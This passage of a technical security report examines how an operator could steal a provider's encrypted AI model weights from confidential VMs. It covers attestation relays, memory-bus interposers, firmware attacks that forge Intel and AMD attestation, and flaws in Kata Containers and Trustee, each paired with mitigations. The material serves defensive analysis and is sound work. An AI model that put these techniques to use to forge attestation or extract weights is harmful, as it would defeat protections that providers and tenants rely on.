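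The dispute has already changed products and standards. The Confidential Computing Consortium archived its vulnerable prototype on 22 July 2026, and *draft-fossati-tls-attestation*, an older IETF draft, was withdrawn the next day. Privasys moved two of its software libraries to post-handshake attestation in September. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's service vulnerable that month. The two camps overlap, since four people helped write both the current intra-handshake draft and the post-handshake one.

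### What a relay can do to key release

The ProVerif models cover a server that attests to a client. In Trustee, the client (the container) attests to the server (the key broker), so the results do not apply directly. But the same attack is easy to work through by hand.

1. The operator opens its own HTTPS connection to the broker and requests the key to the 400 GB model. The broker replies with a nonce.
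2. The operator needs genuine evidence that contains this nonce. It cannot pose as the broker if the container checks the broker's certificate. But if the container also offers attested connections to users, the operator can connect as a user and submit the broker's nonce as its own.
3. The operator passes the resulting evidence to the broker. The measurements, the initdata hash and the GPU results are all correct.
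4. The broker approves the request and sends the key.

If the broker relies on the connection alone, it sends the 32-byte key to the operator, who can then decrypt all the weights without attacking any hardware. If the broker encrypts the key to a public key named in the evidence, as Trustee does, the operator receives only ciphertext, which it can forward or delete but not read. The broker has to confirm that the public key is the one in the evidence. Reddy (2026) warns that checking evidence and keys separately can let an attacker substitute a key or relay the evidence.

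| What the operator does | Broker relies on the connection | Broker encrypts to a key in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Relays genuine evidence | Gets the model's key | Gets ciphertext |
| Substitutes its own public key | Has no need to | Broker refuses |
| Steals the VM's temporary private key | Has no need to | Can decrypt the reply |
| Starts the approved container on another genuine machine | That machine gets the key | That machine gets the key |

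Encrypting to a public key in the evidence does not help once the matching private key has leaked. But for key release, such a leak adds less risk than the severity score indicates. The temporary private key and the model's key end up in the same VM's memory, so an attacker who can read one can probably wait and read the other. This reasoning does not apply if the private key leaks in some other way, such as through a faulty random-number generator.

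An attacker can defeat both brokers by starting the container on another machine, because neither broker checks the machine's identity. The provider could add a list of approved processor identifiers to its policy, and Cocos AI's policy for AMD machines already includes a chip identifier. The provider would need a trustworthy source for the list, and Sardar and colleagues note that participants in the standards debate have asked where a client would get legitimate identifiers.

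### Does attesting first avoid the problem?

In *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, Van Lare (2026) proposes a different remedy on behalf of the security company Anjuna. The customer attests each TEE, gives a shared secret to those that pass, and then uses that secret to set up the private connection. Van Lare argues that an impostor cannot authenticate because it never received the secret.

This works for the final connection if the secret reached only approved machines. But delivering the secret is itself a key release, and the operator can try the same relay then. If the customer sends the secret over a connection whose evidence contains only a nonce, the operator receives the secret and can pass as an approved machine on every later connection. Attesting first does not prevent this on its own, but the customer can prevent it by encrypting the secret to a public key in the evidence or by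 binding the evidence to the finished connection.

A genuine TEE with identical software can attest, and it will receive the secret unless the policy also checks the machine's identity. This contradicts Van Lare, who also says that the method makes diversion impossible because a machine with identical software could not attest. If several machines share one secret, a thief who extracts it from any of them can impersonate all the others until the customer replaces it.

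## Laboratory attacks that read protected memory or forge attestation

Encrypting the model's key to a public key in the evidence stops a relay only if nobody can forge evidence and nobody outside the confidential VM can read its memory. Both conditions depend on the hardware, and between October 2025 and November 2026 researchers published five attacks that broke one or both of them on Intel or AMD server processors. Two require opening the server and fitting a small circuit board. The other three work through the host's software and firmware, which the operator of a shared centre already controls.

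### TEE.fail and encryption that repeats itself

A server's memory is on modules that plug into the motherboard, and data travels between them and the processor along exposed wires. Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP encrypt the data before it leaves the processor, so somebody who taps the wires sees only ciphertext. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) show in *TEE.fail* that an attacker can sometimes defeat this protection using the ciphertext alone. They built an interposer to tap the wires of DDR5, the type of memory in current servers, and first disclosed the attack in October 2025.

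Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The team built its interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron, and tested it on fifth-generation Intel Xeon and AMD Zen 5 processors. The attacker also needs full control of the host's operating system, because the interposer monitors only one memory channel and a TDX server with DDR5 has at least 16. The host must therefore direct the target data to the monitored channel.

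The attack works because the memory encryption is deterministic. Until the encryption key changes, the same data at the same address gives the same ciphertext. An observer can't decrypt a block but can recognise it when it appears again.

This is enough to steal a signing key. To sign a message with ECDSA, a common signature scheme, software picks a secret random number *k* and multiplies a point on a mathematical curve by it. To save time, it first builds a table of multiples of the point, then works through *k* a few bits at a time, fetching the table entry for those bits. With four bits at a time, for example, the table has 16 entries and a 256-bit *k* takes 64 fetches. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each entry as the software filled the table, then matched each later fetch to an entry to learn the next few bits of *k*.

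Anyone who knows *k* can calculate the signing key from a single signature. The signature contains two numbers, *r* and *s*, and the second is

s = k⁻¹(h + r·d) mod n

where *h* is the hash of the message, *d* is the secret signing key and *n* is a public constant. Once *k* is known, only *d* is missing:

d = r⁻¹(s·k − h) mod n

On the Intel server, the researchers extracted the Provisioning Certification Key by watching a single signing operation. Each TDX server has its own such key, with a certificate from Intel, and an Intel program on the server uses it to certify the key that signs attestation reports. With the extracted key, the researchers could certify their own signing keys and sign any TDX report they liked without using a TEE. The server was fully patched, and Intel's attestation status for it was "UpToDate".

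On AMD hardware, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL while it ran inside a confidential VM. AMD's Zen 5 chips have an optional feature called ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading even the encrypted form of a VM's memory, but it does not stop someone who taps the wires to the memory. OpenSSL's signing code takes the same time whatever the key is, which is a standard defence against timing attacks but does not disguise repeated ciphertext.

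An older attack, HyperTheft, extracted model weights directly from ciphertext in 2024, according to a timeline on the website Unmitigated Risk. In the running case, a thief would have little reason to reconstruct weights from patterns in ciphertext, because the same memory holds the data-encryption key, which decrypts the stored files.

Two attacks from earlier in 2025, WireTap and Battering RAM, used interposers on older DDR4 memory. According to Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025), both were specific to third-generation Xeon servers.

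### What an operator can do with a forged report

Suppose the operator of the shared centre extracts the Provisioning Certification Key from one Intel server. The operator then writes an ordinary program that requests the key to the 400 GB model from the provider's key broker. The broker replies with a nonce, and the program fills in a report with that nonce, the approved launch measurement, the approved initdata hash, a current firmware version and a hash of its own public key. The operator can work out the approved values because it starts the genuine container itself.

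The report's signature leads back to Intel, so every check passes. The broker encrypts the model's key to the public key in the report, and the operator has the matching private key. The operator can then decrypt all 5,961 chunks on its own disks without breaking AES or copying a key out of the HSM.

Requiring GPU evidence as well doesn't solve the problem, because whoever forges the CPU report also writes the hash that ties the GPU reports to it. Chuang and colleagues used dstack, a toolkit from Phala Network for running containers under TDX, to present NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as if it were their own. A notebook server and a front end for a language model both passed NVIDIA's attestation while running with no TEE protection.

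The leaked key also endangers people who never used that server. Whoever holds the key can sign forged reports on any computer, and any broker that accepts every up-to-date Intel machine will accept them, wherever the model is supposed to run. Trustee's default resource policy is even looser. Besides the operator, the thief could be anyone who has bought a suitable server, can reach the broker and has a copy of the encrypted files.

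The validators of Secret, a blockchain network with a market value of $57 million, all keep the same master key inside Intel enclaves. TEE.fail extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, which exposed the confidential data of the whole network. This did not require attacking Intel's attestation programs. A model provider that rents space in several centres faces a similar risk. Even if it uses a different data-encryption key in each centre, every copy contains the same weights, so a thief needs to decrypt only one.

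### DDRop and writes that never arrive

In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) built an interposer that interferes with the memory, whereas the TEE.fail interposer only monitors it. They note that earlier DDR5 interposers needed bulky equipment and had to slow the memory down, which made them easier to notice. Theirs is a compact board that runs at full speed, and an attacker can install it in minutes. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding development and assembly. After installing it, the attacker works entirely in software, with control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, the firmware that starts the server.

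The interposer makes a memory module discard a write and hides the error from the processor, so the old contents stay in place. TDX and SEV-SNP keep memory confidential but do not guarantee that the processor always reads back what it last wrote, a property called freshness. Old ciphertext still decrypts correctly, just as an old disk block passes its check in a rollback.

On Intel, the researchers used dropped writes to take over the tables that decide which physical memory each confidential VM can reach. Intel's trusted firmware encrypts these tables and fills every new page of them with empty entries. If those writes are dropped, the page keeps its old contents, which the attacker has prepared. The attacker's own VM can then reach any address in the server's memory. The researchers report that this step works every time.

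They used this access to put another customer's VM into debug mode, which lets the hypervisor read its memory. The victim's data is encrypted under a different key, so any change the attacker makes decrypts to random noise, which has a 50% chance of setting the debug flag. If the attempts are independent, five give about a 97% chance of at least one success. The hypervisor then copies the memory and restores the original ciphertext, and the victim's VM continues to run with its attestation unchanged. In the running case, that memory holds the model's key and the session keys for the GPU link.

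The researchers also forged a measurement by starting their own VM and replacing its recorded launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. The processor then signed the false report with a genuine key. An operator who did this to the model provider would not need to forge the initdata hash, because the host supplies the hash at launch and the operator's VM can skip comparing it with the file. The broker would then release the model's key to software the operator had written to copy it.

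TDX's stronger memory mode, called cryptographic integrity, prevents the attack on another customer's debug flag but not the forged measurement. The researchers report that DDRop can also interfere with AMD's confidential VMs, although they describe forged attestation only for Intel. They disclosed the attack to both companies before publishing.

### Attacks that need no visit to the server

Operators routinely manage the BIOS and hypervisor, so attacks through either one challenge the scheme more directly. AMD designed SEV-SNP to protect a VM even if both are malicious.

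AMD's processors keep a table that records who owns each page of memory and what the owner may do with it. A separate security processor on the chip initialises this table when the server starts. A team at ETH Zurich changed the chip's internal routing so that the security processor's reads and writes went to a graphics card the team controlled. The card returned the expected values, and start-up finished without errors. But part of the real table, including the entry that protects the table itself, was still uninitialised, so the hypervisor could rewrite the protections.

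The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers used the Mior attack to switch on debugging for a VM configured to forbid it, and then read and changed the VM's memory. This worked in all 1,000 attempts. In another test, they copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, whose attestation reports then described the harmless one. Ciphertext hiding was on in both tests and did not prevent either attack.

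XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack run on one AMD EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be vulnerable too, but had no such machines with a BIOS it could change. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. The team still calls the attack software-only, which is reasonable for an AI centre, where servers already contain many PCIe devices. Changing the BIOS is harder. The team modified it to leave the routing settings unlocked, and argues that this is fair because AMD's threat model does not trust the BIOS.

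AMD lists firmware for Mior dated 12 August 2026 and planned to give server makers a platform update in December. Customers are supposed to get the BIOS update from their server maker, so some servers will probably stay vulnerable into 2027.

Skyfall, an attack from a team at ETH Zurich and Google, leaks data through the processor's cache, a small store of recently used data. To find data quickly, the processor uses a short hash of the data's address to predict where it is in the cache. *SKYFALL* explains that an attacker can choose an address with the same hash as a protected one and pick up traces of data it has no permission to read. If the hypervisor deliberately makes a VM fail to start, some of the VM's saved state stays in the cache without the usual clean-up.

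In laboratory tests on AMD EPYC processors, the Skyfall team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM. Such a key would decrypt a provider's weights if they were stored on an encrypted volume. But the team had altered the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the processor's registers, and an operator could not do that to a provider's VM without changing its launch measurement. According to The Hacker News, the team says an attacker could instead use an existing technique, SEV-Step, to advance the VM in small steps until the key appeared. That is plausible, but the use of an altered kernel makes Skyfall a less complete demonstration than Mior. AMD has listed a microcode fix, also dated 12 August, and planned to give server makers the platform update in November.

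### The root seed of AMD's Milan processors

The third host-software attack obtains the secret from which a chip derives its attestation keys. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, tested it on the EPYC 7413, a chip from AMD's Milan generation, the first with SEV-SNP. The attacker needs full control of the host and must be able to replace the server's stored firmware, which an operator can do remotely through the server's maintenance computer.

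AMD had anticipated that attackers would break into old firmware. Each chip has a secret root seed burned into fuses, which are tiny switches that can be set only once. Each layer of firmware has a version number from 0 to 255, and the chip derives a seed for that version by hashing repeatedly. For the first layer, in slightly simplified form,

seed for version v = H^(255 − v)(root seed)

where H^(m) means applying the hash *m* times. Version 10's seed takes 245 hashes and version 11's takes 244. Somebody with version 11's seed can hash it once more to get version 10's, but cannot reverse the hash to get version 12's. An attacker who breaks into old firmware should therefore be unable to sign as newer firmware.

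Shen and Qin got around this by extracting the root seed. They loaded old firmware with a flaw that AMD had disclosed in 2021, which let them run their own code on the security processor. The chip prevented this code from reading the fuses that hold the seed, but not from writing to them. The chip derives its attestation key from the seed, so setting a fuse to 1 changes the key only if the fuse was 0. An attacker can therefore discover all 256 bits by testing one fuse after another. Earlier researchers had needed a physical attack on the chip's power supply to obtain the same seed.

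An attacker with the root seed can forge reports from that chip for any firmware version, including the version the provider requires.

AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes running code through the old flaw as a legacy attack that AMD mitigated in 2021 and that does not work on modern firmware. In April 2026, AMD told the researchers that the seed extraction needed no action because it depends on that earlier flaw. This reply seems inadequate for remote attestation, because an operator can install old firmware on its own server, extract the seed, and then sign reports for the newest version. The flaw is in start-up code that AMD built into the chip at manufacture and cannot replace.

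The researchers suggest that future chips should block writes to these fuses or enforce the seed's error check, which the tested chips have but do not use. They did not test newer generations, so their result is weak evidence about the processors in a new GPU server. But a broker that accepts every AMD chip with SEV-SNP still accepts Milan chips.

### Are physical attacks the makers' problem?

AMD plans no mitigations for TEE.fail because it considers physical attacks out of scope for SEV-SNP (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). Chuang and colleagues report that Intel takes the same position and believes a microcode update cannot change the memory encryption. AMD has made at least one exception, offering fixes for a different physical attack as an extra precaution while still calling it out of scope (*SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*).

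A proper repair would involve a trade-off with memory size. Intel's earlier SGX for PCs used encryption that changed with every write and could detect replayed memory, but it protected at most 512 MB, whereas the server version supports up to 1 TB. The Battering RAM team told The Hacker News (2025) that Intel and AMD had left out freshness checks "in favor of larger protected memory sizes". The 400 GB model is more than 700 times as large as the old limit. *TEE Anchor* concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix was not realistic as of 2026.

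The researchers reply that the makers' exclusion does not fit how people use server TEEs. These rely on the data centre's operator for physical security, but many customers use them to avoid trusting that operator. De Meulemeester and colleagues add that DDRop needs only one short visit, which a technician or contractor could make. Somebody could also plant the device before delivery, or a government could compel access.

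Neither side disputes that the attacks work, and the makers could accept the TEE.fail poster's advice: "Users of TEEs must ensure they trust their cloud." This advice may suit a hospital that already trusts a large cloud company and wants protection from other tenants or a rogue administrator. It is much less useful to a model provider whose cloud company also trains models or rents machines to the provider's rivals. It also does not address Mior, Skyfall or the Milan attack, which need no physical access.

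### Which remedies stop which attacks

A firmware update protects the provider only if the provider's policy also refuses servers without the update. For an earlier flaw that let attackers load malicious microcode, AMD says a confidential VM can verify whether the fix is active. Requiring a minimum firmware version should work against Mior and Skyfall once fixes are available, because neither attack, as its discoverers describe it, lets the attacker choose the version in the attestation report. This requirement doesn't stop the Milan attack, which lets the attacker choose that version, or TEE.fail, which worked on a server that was already up to date.

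A list of approved processors is another defence against forged reports. Intel's and AMD's evidence, or the certificates that come with it, contains an identifier unique to each processor. In *TEE Anchor*, the organisation that manages a group of servers signs a certificate for each identifier, and the verifier checks that the identifier in the evidence has such a certificate. This added about 5 milliseconds on TDX. The check works even if an attacker signs reports with a stolen key, because the maker's certificate ties that key to the processor it came from. The verifier would therefore reject reports signed with a key extracted from a second-hand server, unless that server was on the list. The organisation can also revoke a server's certificate without waiting for Intel or AMD.

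The chip makers have their own versions. Intel offers Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which an owner signs the identifiers of its Intel machines. AMD lets registered cloud companies use an attestation key that identifies the company. But Shen and Qin note that this key relies on the chip's ordinary attestation key for secure delivery, so a stolen root seed would probably put the company's key at risk too.

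Proof of location also checks a second device in the server. In *Proof of Cloud*, Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) combine the TEE's report with evidence from a TPM, a security chip with a certificate issued by the cloud company, and check that both come from the same physical machine. They built a prototype on Intel TDX servers in Google Cloud. The method does not yet work on AMD, because SEV-SNP lacks the post-launch measurements it needs. It is also slower than checking a processor list, since reading the TPM takes roughly 300 to 550 milliseconds.

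Both methods establish who owns a server but rely on the owner to say where it is. If someone takes an approved server to a workshop overnight, it can still pass both checks, because its processor, TPM and certificates go with it.

They also leave the operator's own servers open to attack. Rezabek and colleagues trust the data centre to protect its machines physically, reasoning that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and revenue than it could gain. *TEE Anchor* likewise excludes attackers with physical access to the organisation's own servers. In the shared centre, both assumptions mean trusting the operator, the party that the model provider fears most.

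A provider can reduce this dependence by compiling its own list. It could inspect each server at installation, including the memory slots, record the processor's identifier, seal the case and install cameras that the operator does not control. The provider needs both the list and the physical security. The list would stop the operator from forging evidence with a key from a server in another building, and the seals and cameras would make it harder to fit an interposer to a listed server.

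| Attack | Minimum firmware version | List of approved processors | Seals and cameras on approved servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail | No help, the tested server was up to date | Stops keys stolen from other servers | Guard against an interposer |
| DDRop | Unlikely to help, because the hardware lacks freshness checks | Stops reports from other servers | Guard against an interposer |
| Mior | Stops it once the server has the fix | Stops reports from other servers | No help against host software |
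| Skyfall | Stops it once the server has the fix | Keeps the provider's key off other servers | No help against host software |
| Milan seed extraction | No help, the attacker chooses the version | Stops it if the list contains no Milan chips | No help against host software |

### From the laboratory to a working centre

Mior's 1,000 successes are strong evidence about the tested chip but much weaker evidence about other chip models. In general, these experiments show that an attack is possible on particular hardware with the stated access. They don't show that anyone has stolen a model this way from a working AI centre.

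Unlike most intruders, the researchers also owned the servers, chose the software and could restart the machines whenever they liked. Extracting the Milan seed bit by bit requires a restart for each of its 256 bits. One dishonest technician would struggle to hide those restarts on a busy production server, but a company that runs the centre could do the extraction on a spare machine. Laboratory results are therefore a better guide to what an operator can do than to what an outsider or a single employee can do.

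The $159 cost of DDRop covers the parts but not the expertise of researchers from four institutions. However, the team has published the schematics, board files and firmware, so the next attacker can skip much of the development. Even the old estimate of $170,000 would hardly deter a company that could gain a model worth far more.

The lack of known thefts is only weak reassurance, because some of these attacks leave little for the victim to find. A forged report leaves one trace, the broker's record of another key release. A provider that compares these records with the containers it knows to be running might notice the extra release, but the operator could pass it off as a restart. If the operator instead reads the memory of a container that already has the key, the broker receives no request to record.

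## Flaws reported in the container and key-broker software

A provider could lose its 400 GB model through a programming mistake even if it rents servers on which none of those hardware attacks work. Kata Containers and Trustee supply the software between the hardware and the key. Public records from September 2025 to August 2026 describe five flaws in that software that affect the scheme. Their severity scores come from two versions of the same scale.

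| Flaw | Check that failed | Affected versions | Fixed in | Severity | What the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-58354 | Comparison of initdata with the hardware report | Kata 3.20.0 and earlier, on Intel TDX | 3.21.0 | 6.9 | Control of the host |
| CVE-2025-61779 | Administrator's login | Trustee before 0.15.0 | 0.15.0 | 8.7 | A network connection to the broker |
| CVE-2026-41326 | Rule on copying files | Kata 3.4.0 to 3.28.0 | 3.29.0 | 8.2 to 8.8 | Control of the host |
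| CVE-2026-64676 | Policy check on two requests | Kata before 4.0.0 | 4.0.0 | 5.7 | Control of the host, and an optional feature switched on |
| CVE-2026-77176 | Rule on attaching directories | Kata releases including 3.32.0 | 4.1.0 | 8.1 | Control of the host |

### A missing login check in Trustee

Trustee's administrator has to prove possession of a private key before changing a policy. Before version 0.15.0, Trustee did not check for this proof on the interface for the attestation policy, which turns measurements into a verdict. According to GCVE's *CVE-2025-61779* (2025), any client could replace that policy over the network without an account.

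An operator could have installed a policy that approves every genuine confidential VM, started one with its own software, and requested the model's key. Running the broker on the provider's premises would not have prevented this, because the broker has to accept connections from the centre. Attestation would not have prevented it either, because the evidence would have described the operator's software accurately and the broker would have approved it under the new policy.

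Updating Trustee closes the interface, but it probably doesn't restore any policy that somebody has already replaced, so a provider that ran an old version should compare its policies with a clean copy. Trustee also had an earlier flaw that let an attacker on the network replace a key inside an attestation token and still have the broker accept the token, according to releasealert.dev.

### Writing into a container after launch

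Kubernetes has to pass small files, such as network settings, to a pod, so the Kata agent's policy lets the host copy files into one shared directory. The policy checked that each file's destination was in that directory. But the host could also create a symbolic link, a file that points to another location, and the policy did not check where the link pointed.

A host could use this flaw to overwrite programs inside the VM and extract data, according to a notice that Solar Designer forwarded to a public security mailing list (*CVE-2026-41326*, 2026). Edgeless Systems' Contrast had the same flaw, which, according to GitLab's *GHSA-rh99-wc69-c255* (2026), "effectively amounts to a full guest takeover".

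The container would have passed every check at launch, because all its files were genuine then. The flawed agent and policy also matched the reference values, since the provider had approved those versions. If the host then overwrote a program, a second attestation would report the same launch measurement as the first. The VM had already checked the image's signature during download. The dm-verity hashes cover blocks that the kernel reads from a protected disk, whereas Contrast keeps the containers' file systems in encrypted memory, according to Edgeless Systems' *Security considerations*. Encryption keeps the host from reading that memory directly, but the agent can still change a file there at the host's request.

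Markus Rudy of Edgeless Systems wrote the fix. It bans links at the top level of the shared directory and requires all other links to stay below their own location. It changes both the agent and genpolicy, the tool that generates the agent's policy.

### Attached directories and memory requests

The host also tells the agent which directories to attach, or mount, to a container and where. Policies from genpolicy checked these requests too loosely. *CVE-2026-77176*, which Huber (2026) wrote for Kata's vulnerability team, says a malicious host could mount paths over sensitive locations or supply content of its own choice. The container might then read the attacker's file instead of its own. Corgea's *Contrast vulnerability allows arbitrary host data Injection into container VOLUME mount points* describes a milder flaw of this kind in Contrast in 2025, with a severity of 3.5.

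Here the mistake is in the policy, which the provider generates and puts in initdata. Attestation would confirm that the VM had received the flawed policy. Even if an operator installed a repaired Kata on every server, the vulnerability would remain until the provider generated a new policy and approved its hash.

In CVE-2026-64676, the agent accepted two requests belonging to an optional memory-management feature without checking them against its policy. If the feature was on, the host could force the VM to move data out of memory and slow the container down. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-64676* (2026) says that the flaw did not disclose memory or let the host run code. The flaw gave the operator little new power, since an operator can already deprive a container of resources or stop it. Attestation would not have revealed the missing check, although it could show that the feature was on if the setting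 was part of a measured file.

All three flaws matter most to providers that had written a strict policy, because under a permissive policy the host could simply request a shell. Red Hat's *Implement 'Secure by Default' Kata Agent Policy for all CoCo Deployments* records that version 1.11 of the company's container product changed the default policy from permissive to restrictive, so users no longer have to tighten it themselves.

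### A flaw that made the evidence misleading

For a model provider, the initdata flaw of September 2025 may have been the worst of the five, although it has the second-lowest score. On Intel TDX, a host could make the VM skip checking the initdata file against the processor's report by causing selected input and output operations to fail. According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58354* (2025), an attacker could launch any workload and still attest to Trustee as a harmless one.

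The broker would have received a genuine signature, an approved launch measurement and the approved initdata hash, so it would have sent the key to a container that the operator had chosen. The other Kata flaws require the attacker to interfere with the provider's container, but this one let the operator use its own.

A provider should not rank its repairs by severity score alone. Scores for the same flaw can rest on different assumptions. The US vulnerability database gives the file-copying flaw 8.2, based on an attacker on the network with no privileges, while Red Hat's *CVE-2026-41326* gives it 8.8, based on a local attacker with low privileges. The project's advisory rates it critical. None of these ratings indicates whether the attacker would obtain a model's key.

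### Tenants who take over the host

In July 2026, the Kata team disclosed a flaw that could give control of the host to a customer, not just the operator's staff. A user who could set a certain option on a pod and refer to a configuration file visible to the host could run programs on the host as root, the account with full privileges. *Vulnerability in Kata Containers runtimes (both rust and go) (CVE-2026-50540)* (Solar Designer, 2026) lists versions up to 3.32.0 as affected, with a fix in 4.0.0.

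This flaw alone does not expose another tenant's confidential VM, which is built to withstand a hostile host, but it would let a neighbouring tenant exploit the flaws that require control of the host. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Kata-Containers/Kata-Containers package* lists two more flaws from 2026 that let an attacker reach the host from a pod or its VM. Even a provider that trusts its operator therefore has reason to fix the host-to-container flaws promptly.

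### How quickly repairs reached users

The Kata team warned Linux distributors of the file-copying flaw on 16 April 2026 and published it six days later, when patches were available. The fix spread slowly. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41326* (2026) lists a fixed build for one version of Red Hat's OpenShift, with a build number that dates it to 10 June. In the meantime, Red Hat had no workaround that met its own standards. Fedora's entry in Red Hat Bugzilla's *CVE-2026-41326 kata-containers* (2026) was still marked "new" in August.

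MITRE's *CVE-2026-77176* (2026) records that Red Hat received the report of the mount flaw on 17 August and that the flaw became public on 20 August. Huber's notice of the same day says that developers had merged the fix but not yet released version 4.1.0. Anyone waiting for the release was exposed to a publicly known flaw in the meantime.

Notices of flaws can also reach the public mailing list late. The one about file copying arrived three weeks after disclosure, and the one about gaining root on the host arrived after about five weeks. Solar Designer, who helps run the lists, noticed that both were missing while compiling statistics.

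Warning distributors privately also fits this threat model badly. Solar Designer names Amazon, which runs data centres, among the companies with duties on the private list. An early warning normally helps such a company protect its customers, but confidential computing treats the company that runs the servers as a possible attacker, and that company may learn of a flaw six days before the model provider does. There is no sign that anyone has misused such a warning, but a provider with valuable weights should ask the Kata team whether it can receive these warnings too.

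### Audits and the meaning of a growing list

Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum counted a single published advisory for Confidential Containers in December 2024. The longer list since then could mean that the software has become worse, that it has more features, or that more people are looking for flaws. Some evidence supports the last explanation. An outside researcher, Adam Korcz, reported the mount flaw, and an engineer at a company that depends on Kata fixed the file-copying flaw. According to its old release notes, Confidential Containers at first had no private channel for reporting vulnerabilities, so the short list from that time is weak evidence that the software had few flaws.

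The records are more useful for showing where mistakes occur. Ylinen and Feldman-Fizthum named the interface between the host and the Kata agent as the main example of a boundary that needs careful scrutiny, and three of the five flaws are in that interface. More flaws probably remain, but their number cannot be estimated from the records.

Neither Kata nor Trustee appears to have a published independent audit, which would be better evidence. CNCF's *CRI-O completes second OSTIF audit* (2026) reports that the security firm X41 D-Sec audited CRI-O, a program that passes container images to Kubernetes, in late 2025. CRI-O runs on the host, though, which the scheme already treats as hostile, so its quality barely affects whether the weights stay secret.

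Audits of comparable products have also found many flaws. Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) reports 28 issues, eight of them high-severity, from 12 weeks of work on Meta's AI service. One was that attestation did not guarantee fresh evidence. Meta fixed the vulnerabilities that threatened users' privacy. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) concludes that "every unmeasured input and missing validation can become a vulnerability", which also describes the Kata flaws well. However, the WhatsApp audit missed the relay attack on Meta's attested connections.

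zkSecurity's *Audit of dstack* (2025) describes a smaller audit, in which two consultants examined parts of the dstack toolkit's code between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Among other findings, they reported that the production image contained a helper program for communicating with the host that should not have been there. They recommended further audits.

dstack was one of eight systems with a flaw in their disk encryption. All eight used LUKS2, a Linux format in which a header at the start of the disk specifies the cipher. The host could edit the header to specify a cipher that does nothing, and the VM would then treat an unencrypted disk as encrypted. Trail of Bits' *Vulnerabilities in LUKS2 disk encryption for confidential VMs* (2025) explains that the VM would then write its secrets to that disk. The attack could expose a training job's checkpoints, but it would not decrypt weights that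 the provider had encrypted before upload. Trail of Bits found the first case on 8 October 2025, and seven of the eight projects had fixes by 30 October. The eighth, Confidential Containers, replied that it did not yet use the code in production.

None of these records describes an attack on a working system. CISA notes that demonstration code is public for the Trustee and file-copying flaws, and it notes no exploitation of the mount flaw. Trail of Bits saw no sign of exploitation of the disk flaw. In October 2026, EPSS, which forecasts the chance that attackers will exploit a flaw within 30 days, put that chance at roughly 0.4% each for the Trustee and file-copying flaws. But such forecasts depend on detected attacks, and an operator's own attack could go undetected because the operator controls its servers' logs.

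### Replacing approved versions after a flaw

Trail of Bits advises anyone who checks attestation reports to reject unpatched versions. Judging by the five records, the minimum versions would be Kata 4.1.0 and Trustee 0.15.0. Trustee belongs to the provider, which can update it. The provider cannot set a minimum version for Kata as it can for processor firmware, because the evidence contains hashes of the VM's contents but no Kata version number. It has to obtain and approve the hash of each repaired build instead.

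It also has to know which hash a repair changes. The repairs to the initdata comparison and the memory requests are in the VM's image, so they change the launch measurement. The mount repair changes the generated policy, which changes the initdata hash. The file-copying repair changes both the image and the policy, and therefore both hashes. A provider that replaced only the image would keep the faulty rule in the policy.

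As with processor firmware, the provider must also delete the old values. Edgeless Systems explains that Contrast treats all workloads with the same policy as equal, so a container with a known flaw passes for as long as its policy is approved. For a routine update, the provider can give the operator a short deadline. After a flaw like the one in the initdata comparison, it seems safer to delete the old values at once and accept that containers cannot restart until the operator has updated.

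A container that is already running stays vulnerable until somebody restarts it, and a dishonest operator has no reason to do so. If nobody has taken over the container first, hourly attestation would limit this exposure because the broker would refuse the old launch measurement.

The broker's administrator interface needs as much protection as the vault. NVIDIA FLARE's *HashiCorp Vault and Trustee KBS Joint Deployment Guide* describes Trustee as a front end that checks clients and passes them keys from the vault. Whoever can change Trustee's policies can therefore obtain those keys without breaking into the vault. The provider should count this interface as part of the trusted computing base, let containers reach only the parts of the broker they need, and accept policy changes only from its own network. It should also record every change where the broker cannot overwrite it, so that staff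 can spot a policy nobody in the company wrote.

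## What remains exposed in a cluster with many tenants

Even if Kata and Trustee had no flaws left, they would protect only what happens inside a confidential VM, but a large training job depends on much more of the cluster. Suppose the model provider fine-tunes its 400 GB model on a data owner's records, using eight servers with eight B200 GPUs each. A scheduler assigns the job to servers, the records and checkpoints pass through shared storage, and the servers exchange data at every step.

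*If it's shared, it's vulnerable* (Kaiser, 2026) lists five parts of a Kubernetes cluster that confidential containers do not cover: the control plane, the network, storage, the identity system and telemetry (measurements of timing and resource use). Kaiser works on these containers at NVIDIA, so he is describing the limits of technology he helps develop.

### What the scheduler can see and change

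The control plane stores each pod's specification in the etcd database. For the training job, the specification contains the image's name, the number of GPUs, the initdata and any ordinary settings. Kaiser warns that one etcd holds every tenant's secrets without separating them record by record, and that one leaked credential can expose every tenant's cluster. A thief with that credential wouldn't find the model's key, because the broker sends it only to an attested VM, but could read a storage password that the provider had left among the ordinary Kubernetes secrets.

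Kubernetes also gives each pod a service token, which proves the pod's identity to other services. Since the control plane issues the tokens, a dishonest operator can issue one to its own pod. A storage service or vault that checks only the token would then give the operator's pod access.

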